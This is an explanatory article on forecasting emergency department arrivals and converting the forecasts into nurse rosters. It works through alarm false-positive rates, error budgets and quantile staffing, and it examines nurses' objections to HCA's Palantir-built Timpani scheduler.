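Forecasts for the next two days have to include patients who are not yet sick. In *Probabilistic forecasting of hourly emergency department arrivals*, Rostami-Tabar, Browell and Svetunkov (2023) forecast a distribution of arrivals for each of the next 48 hours at a Welsh hospital. They scored the forecasts by quantile loss and by quantile bias, the gap between each percentile's stated and actual coverage.

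In Open Forecasting's *Story of "Probabilistic forecasting of hourly emergency department arrivals"*, Svetunkov describes a comparison in which two models did best. One was a flexible regression that lets the spread of arrivals vary as well as the average, and the other was ADAM, an elaborate form of exponential smoothing. Gradient boosting did poorly, he thinks because it couldn't follow changes in the level of demand. Prophet also did poorly, but the team gave it no outside inputs, and ADAM is Svetunkov's specialty. The comparison therefore shows what an expert can achieve with a well-adapted model more than which method is best.

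Models that used a Poisson distribution did worse than those that used continuous distributions, even though arrivals are counted in whole numbers. This is possibly because arrivals varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, as they did in Santiago. The forecast ranges would then be too narrow.

Some busy days are easy to foresee. Arrivals at the Welsh hospital drop at Christmas and rise right afterwards, so Svetunkov included a flag in ADAM for each holiday and another for the day after. The calendar is one of the few predictors available weeks ahead. In *A Temporal Fusion Transformer for Long-term Explainable Prediction of Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Caldas and Soares (2022) used it with past counts to produce prediction intervals for Portuguese emergency departments over four weeks.

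### Surge alarms

A hospital may only want to know whether tomorrow will be a surge day. Studies that predict crowding states often treat the task as this kind of yes-or-no classification, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*. Accuracy is a poor measure of such forecasts because, if one day in 20 is a surge day, a model that never predicts a surge is right 95% of the time.

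Two other measures are more useful. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of surges that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of ordinary days that do. If a fraction *r* of all days are surges, then:

share of alarms that are real = s × r ÷ [s × r + f × (1 − r)]

Suppose an alarm catches 80% of surges and sounds on 10% of ordinary days.

| How common surges are | Alarms a year | Share that are real |
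|---|---|---|
| One day in 5 | 88 | 67% |
| One day in 20 | 49 | 30% |
| One day in 100 | 39 | 7% |

The alarm is equally good in every row, but when surges are rare, most alarms are false because there are so many more ordinary days. Staff who see 13 false alarms for each real one will probably stop responding.

A hospital can turn any forecast of patient numbers into an alarm by choosing a trigger level. The Alabama waiting-room forecast shows why the trigger should usually be lower than the level that counts as a surge. The next table gives estimates of how well an alarm for 38 or more people waiting would work, assuming an ideal forecast with an R² of 0.56 and counts that follow a bell curve. About 2.3% of hours would be that crowded.

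| Alarm sounds if the forecast is at least | Crowded hours caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10% | 63% |
| 33 | 37% | 37% |
| 28 | 73% | 18% |

An alarm set to sound when the forecast reaches 38 would miss nine out of ten crowded hours, because the forecast seldom goes that high. Lowering the trigger to 28 would catch nearly three-quarters of them, but the alarm would sound in 9% of all hours, or about two hours a day, and more than four-fifths of those alarms would be false. That many false alarms might be acceptable if the response is a phone call to the wards, but probably not if it means canceling operations.

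## How accurate must a forecast be to support staffing decisions?

A forecast is accurate enough for staffing when a better one would rarely change the roster. That depends partly on how many patients one nurse can cover and whether a shortage is worse than a surplus, and an accuracy score doesn't account for either.

### From 85 patients to eight nurses

To turn a forecast of arrivals into a roster, a manager first estimates how long patients will stay and how much nursing they will need. Suppose an ED expects 85 patients tomorrow, the average stay is four hours, and each nurse can look after four patients at a time:

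nurse-hours = arrivals × average stay ÷ patients per nurse = 85 × 4 ÷ 4 = 85

12-hour shifts = 85 ÷ 12 = 7.1

With these figures, each patient needs one nurse-hour. Seven nurses can cover 84 patients and eight can cover 96, so a manager who rounds up will roster eight for any forecast from 85 to 96. In Tampa, the average errors of SARIMA and XGBoost differed by 0.01 patients a day, or about half a minute of one nurse's time.

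A forecast also needs to get the time of day right, because patients can still be left waiting if the daily total is correct but the evening figure is wrong. If 60% of the work falls in the day shift, that shift needs 51 nurse-hours, or five nurses after rounding up, and the night shift needs 34, or three.

The manager then has to find eight people who are qualified, rested and free to work.

### What the count leaves out

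Even a perfect forecast of patient numbers would leave the workload uncertain. A patient with a sprained ankle might need 20 minutes of nursing, and one with sepsis several hours. If nursing time per patient has a standard deviation of one hour, the total for 85 patients has a standard deviation of √85, or about 9.2 nurse-hours.

The average stay also changes from day to day, for example when admitted patients wait in the ED because the wards are full. If the average stay typically differs from the manager's estimate by 10%, that adds an error of 8.5 nurse-hours.

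If each of the eight nurses has a 5% chance of being off sick for a 12-hour shift, independently of the others, the department should expect to lose 4.8 nurse-hours, with a standard deviation of 12 × √(8 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 7.4 nurse-hours.

If these errors are independent, their variances add. The first figure in the table is close to the RMSE of the best Tampa forecasts, and the others come from the assumptions above.

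| Source of error | Typical error (nurse-hours) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of arrivals | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Differences between patients | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Average stay | 8.5 | 17.8 |
| Sickness absence | 7.4 | 19.3 |

Cutting the error in arrivals by 10% would reduce the total by only about 4%. A perfect forecast would reduce it by about 10% and still leave random variation of 9.2 patients.

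The errors may not be independent, since a flu wave can bring in more patients and keep nurses at home in the same week. If the errors in patient arrivals and nurse absence always rose and fell together, those two alone would add up to 20.0 nurse-hours instead of 14.6.

### When a shortage costs more than a surplus

An unneeded nurse-hour costs the hospital an hour's wage, but being an hour short can mean longer waits, overtime and patients who leave before anyone sees them. A hospital that considers a shortage worse should therefore staff for more than the expected number of patients.

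Let Cᵤ be the cost of being one patient's worth of staff short and Cₒ the cost of having one too many. Let F be the probability that the planned staff will be enough. Adding capacity for one more patient saves Cᵤ if the department turns out to need it and wastes Cₒ if it doesn't. It is worth adding as long as:

(1 − F) × Cᵤ > F × Cₒ

The two sides are equal when:

F = Cᵤ ÷ (Cᵤ + Cₒ)

The best staffing level is therefore a quantile of demand, which a model can forecast directly if researchers train it on quantile loss. If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, F is 3 ÷ 4, so the hospital should staff for the 75th percentile. On a bell curve, that is 0.674 standard deviations above the mean:

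85 + 0.674 × 12.6 = 93.5 patients

The Tampa results give almost the same answer without assuming a bell curve. Huang and colleagues report a median error of 7.9 patients for XGBoost. If forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, arrivals exceed the forecast by more than 7.9 on a quarter of days, so the 75th percentile of arrivals is about 93.

| Cost of one short : cost of one too many | Quantile | Patients to staff for | 12-hour shifts | Nurses, rounded up |
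|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 33% | 79.6 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 85.0 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 3 : 1 | 75% | 93.5 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 101.1 | 8.4 | 9 |

Staffing for the right quantile can save as much as a large gain in accuracy. If the ED could staff for exactly the mean of 85 patients, the average shortage and the average surplus would both be 5.0 patients. The daily cost, in units of Cₒ, would be 3 × 5.0 + 5.0 = 20. Staffing for the quantile, 93.5 patients, cuts the average shortage to 1.9 and raises the average surplus to 10.4, so the cost falls to 16. To save as much while staffing for the mean, the ED would need to reduce its RMSE from 12.6 to 10.0, close to the minimum of 9.2 set by chance.

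A worse model might not change the roster on a typical day. With the Tampa LSTM's RMSE of 15.8, the target for a forecast of 85 would be 95.7, which still requires eight nurses. The LSTM would lead to poor staffing on other days, when it forecast 85 but a better model would have forecast 100.

Allowing for the other sources of error matters more in this example. Adding the expected absences and using the total error of 19.3 gives:

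85 + 4.8 + 0.674 × 19.3 = 103 nurse-hours

That is 8.6 shifts, or nine nurses. A hospital that applied the rule only to the count would roster one fewer.

The rule assumes that every missing nurse-hour does the same harm, but waiting times rise faster as a department fills up. In the simplest queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average number of people present is u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. With capacity for 96 patients a day, the average is 3.8 people if 76 arrive, 7.7 if 85 arrive and 47 if 94 arrive. An ED is busy for only part of the day, so its queue would not grow that long. Still, nine extra patients do much more harm than nine fewer do good, so a department that usually runs close to its limit should use a higher cost ratio.

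No formula can supply the ratio. Managers can look up hourly wages and overtime rates, but they have to judge how much weight to give a four-hour wait for someone in pain.

### Can a 20-bed ED absorb 20 extra patients?

Huang and colleagues write that most EDs could probably absorb an error of 20 patients a day without major disruption to staffing. Their best models came within that margin on about 90% of days. Their own 20-bed ED sees about 85 patients a day, so an error of 20 patients is about 24% of its daily demand.

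At one nurse-hour per patient, 20 extra patients need 1.7 more nursing shifts. If the department had staffed for exactly 85 patients and 105 came, each nurse would have about five patients at a time instead of four. With a four-hour stay, the average number of patients in the department would rise from 14 to 17.5. If the busiest hours have 30% more patients than average, the peak would rise from 18 to 23, three more than the ED's 20 beds. The department might cope, but some patients would wait longer or lie in a corridor.

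A forecast that is 20 too high is easier to manage than one that is 20 too low, because it wastes less than two nurses' shifts. The margin allows both errors equally.

A 20-patient margin is also a fairly easy test. Given how much Tampa's counts vary, forecasting the long-run average every day would come within 20 patients about 73% of the time. Interpolating between the published figures suggests that XGBoost missed by more than 12 patients, the workload of one nurse in this example, on roughly three days in ten.

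In a department with 400 patients a day, 20 patients would be only 5% of demand and would take up fewer than two of about 33 shifts. A margin set as a number of nurses, or as a share of the roster, would be easier to compare between sites. Huang and colleagues chose their margins for relevance to staffing but did not test them against waiting times or overtime. They recommend studying what happens after a hospital starts using the forecasts.

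### Calling people in and moving them around

A hospital that can change its roster at short notice needs a less accurate forecast when it first draws that roster up. In the ED that Hu, Chan and colleagues studied, managers could call in surge nurses a day before the shift, but the later forecast's typical error was only about 11% smaller. If the same were true of the 85-patient ED, its RMSE would fall from 12.6 to 11.2, and the typical change between the two forecasts would be:

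√(12.6² − 11.2²) = 5.8 patients

The forecast would then change by 12 patients or more, enough to add or remove a nurse, on only about 4% of days. Smaller changes could also change the rounded number of nurses, but on most days the update would give a manager little reason to alter the roster.

*Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing* (Hu, Chan and Dong, 2025) used simulations to estimate how forecast-based staffing would affect costs. The results suggested that planning the basic roster and the surge nurses together could cut annual staffing costs by 10% to 16% while still giving patients timely care. The simulations assumed that surge nurses would arrive as planned, which may not happen in practice.

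Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2021) examined that assumption in *Beyond ratios*, a simulation of hospital wards rather than EDs. They compared a roster set for average demand with a higher one and with a lower one that relied more on borrowed and temporary nurses. The higher roster cost more but led to better patient outcomes. Most of the savings from the lower roster came from shifts that remained understaffed, and longer patient stays offset much of those savings. This supports staffing above mean demand, in line with the unequal-cost rule when shortages are expensive.

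Sharing staff between sites can also help make up for forecast error. Suppose two EDs each expect 85 patients and have independent errors of 12.6. If each is staffed separately at the 75th percentile, together they need 17 nurse-hours more than the expected workload requires. If nurses can move freely between the two, the combined error is √2 × 12.6 = 17.8, and they need only 12 extra nurse-hours. The saving is smaller when both EDs are busy on the same days.

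The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) tried something similar with anesthesiologists at 11 hospitals. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Data-Driven Staffing Model Delivers Major Cost Savings* (2026), a press release from an operations research association, planners assigned each doctor to a hospital or an on-call pool six weeks before surgery, then moved the on-call doctors three days before surgery using updated forecasts. Daily overtime fell by nearly 13 hours and idle time by 14 hours across the group.

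Those reductions were worth $8,382 a day, but extra on-call pay offset about three-quarters of that, leaving a net saving of $2,199. INFORMS puts the annual saving at more than $800,000, which is $2,199 multiplied by 365. If the daily figure applies only to weekdays, when hospitals do most planned surgery, the annual saving would be closer to $570,000.

UPMC's result is evidence that a staffing system built on forecasts can save money in daily use. But the press release doesn't describe a comparison group or separate the value of the updated forecasts from that of having an on-call pool. Planned surgery is also easier to predict three days ahead than ED arrivals.

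### Nurses' objections to Timpani

HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital chain, schedules nurses with Timpani, a tool it developed with the software company Palantir. HCA introduced it in 2023 and now uses it at about 130 of its 190 locations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarizes a *Wired* report. Nurses told *Wired* that Timpani often schedules too few nurses, particularly on Sundays, or too few experienced ones. A critical-care nurse and union leader in Florida requested 50 particular shifts over four months and got a different shift more than half the time.

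A union leader at an HCA psychiatric center in Missouri claims that several colleagues quit over Timpani and that workplace injuries rose in the tool's first year. These allegations are serious, but they don't establish that Timpani was the cause.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), an AI Now Institute report, examines Timpani and two other hospital tools. A Chinese-language news brief, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), summarizes the main findings. Nurses reported that Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. The evidence came from eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60, all members of the union National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

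HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members don't measure how well the software works, and that the software has saved nursing managers a great deal of time. It also told *Wired* that describing the tool as designed to cut staffing at patients' expense was misleading. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) later announced a demonstration in Tampa on 2 December to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir. Two days later, Targeted News Service listed a new National Nurses United report, *Programmed to Understaff*.

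HCA's own figures mostly concern convenience. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) reports that Timpani met 98% of nurses' requests not to work on a given day. HCA later gave *Wired* a figure equivalent to 99%. Even so, a nurse who asks for 50 days off in a year has about a 64% chance of at least one refusal at the first rate and 39% at the second. The Missouri nurse said that essentially everyone there had been scheduled on a requested day off within a year, which suggests that the site did worse than HCA's average or that nurses there made more requests.

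HCA also reports that more than 98% of schedules include a mix of skills and experience. Neither this figure nor the one for meeting requests for days off measures whether wards have enough nurses.

### What is known of Timpani's forecasts?

Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules* says Timpani, HCA's scheduling system, combines predicted patient volume with each nurse's skills and preferences to generate a schedule. HCA does not appear to have published how accurate those predictions are, how far ahead it makes them or what baseline they beat. National Nurses United says the company has rejected its requests for information about the technology.

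Without that information, outsiders can't tell why a Sunday shift was short. An inaccurate forecast is only one possibility.

| Possible cause | What the hospital's records would show |
|---|---|
| Forecast too low | More patients came than the forecast |
| Staffing target too low | The forecast was right, but the target allowed too few nurses for that many patients |
| Not enough nurses available | The schedule had unfilled shifts |
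| Sickness absence | The schedule had enough nurses, but some did not come |

The unequal-cost rule also helps explain the dispute over whether Timpani's purpose is to cut staffing. Two hospitals could each forecast 85 patients with the same error. If one treats a shortage as three times as bad as a surplus, it will staff for about 93. If the other treats a surplus as twice as bad as a shortage, it will staff for about 80. The difference is 14 nurse-hours, or more than one nurse a day, and it would not show up in any measure of forecast accuracy. HCA would have to disclose its staffing targets as well as its forecast errors to settle the dispute.

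### Who can override the schedule?

HCA says that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions. The early account in Becker's Hospital Review describes a manager reviewing each schedule, and a director in Tennessee describes doing the same in HCA's 2025 article. But nurses told *Wired* that although some local managers could edit schedules at first, they must now send problems to a central team in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the nurses. Two of the nurses said that when the team refuses, attempts to swap shifts succeed only about half the time.

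These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the "nursing leaders" with the final say may not work on the ward concerned. Wells and Park open their report with a fictional nurse, based on several real ones, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduler. According to *Wired*, Palantir has emphasized that its customers are responsible for their own data, policies and decisions. That makes HCA responsible for the schedules without making any particular person there responsible.

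Central control of staffing can stop a manager from favoring friends, and a central team can see which hospitals have nurses to spare. But a local manager may know things that aren't in the model's data, such as that all the nurses on a shift are recent graduates.

Managers keep more control at Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, where they can adjust the schedules that software generates. *Optimization Automates Emergency Department Nurse Scheduling at Hartford Hospital* describes the software, which has been in use since March 2023 and collects preferences from more than 200 ED nurses. It replaced a process that took more than 88 hours of manual work per cycle. The projected saving is about $720,000 a year.

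A hospital can check whether its managers' staffing changes help by weighing the shortages they prevent against the surpluses they create. If being one nurse short costs three times as much as having one too many, adding a nurse is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing one is above one in four. Suppose managers add a nurse to 40 shifts and the nurse is needed on 15 of them. The managers were right to add the nurses, even though most weren't needed, because avoiding 15 shortages saved 45 units and the 25 surpluses cost 25.

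This check requires the hospital to keep the original forecast, the first schedule and every later change. In July 2026, a former HCA data science manager sued the company, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about the scheduling tool Timpani. She accuses HCA of routinely deleting data that Timpani uses to build schedules, which she says prevented anyone from auditing how well the tool worked. HCA had not formally responded in court when *Wired* published its report.
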